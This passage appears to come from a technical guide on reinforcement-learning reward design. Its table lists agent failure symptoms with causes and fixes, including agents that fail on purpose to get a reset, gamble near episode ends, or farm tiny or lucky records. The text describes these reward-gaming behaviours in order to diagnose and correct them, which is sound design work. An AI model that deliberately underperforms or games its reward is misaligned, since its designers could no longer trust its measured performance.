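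A correction must also preserve the agent's performance on its real task, so the designer should compare that performance before and after the change. The table below lists common symptoms and the correction to try first for each.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First correction to try | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles only in the last few steps | Known end date | End episodes at random, or mix in the ordinary score | Less predictable episodes, or a penalty for detours |
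| Gambles below the record with many steps left | Discount factor too low, or no safe progress left | Raise the discount factor; if safe progress has run out, mix in the ordinary score | Slower learning, or fewer bold attempts |
| Gambles just before an episode would end | Capped losses or a deadline for recovery | Charge the full loss and remove the deadline | Larger swings in reward |
| Fails on purpose to get a reset | Training counts rewards after the reset | Stop counting them, or charge for the reset | Less incentive to protect later episodes |
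| Behaves the same at the record and below it | Hidden record | Show the agent its distance below the record | A larger state to learn |
| Avoids a necessary detour | Loss charge too high | Lower the charge and refund it on recovery | Weaker protection against gambling |
| Performs well on average but sometimes fails badly | Average reward hides rare disasters | Limit dangerous actions, or apply CVaR to the score | Lower average performance |
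| Learns nothing under a risk-averse objective | The worst runs all earn the same | Use a method that learns from every run | More complex training |
| Sets many tiny records | Fixed bonus per record | Pay by the size of the gain | Rewards that vary more in size |
| Sets records that disappear on a second run | Lucky scores | Rerun the winner with new seeds | More computing time |
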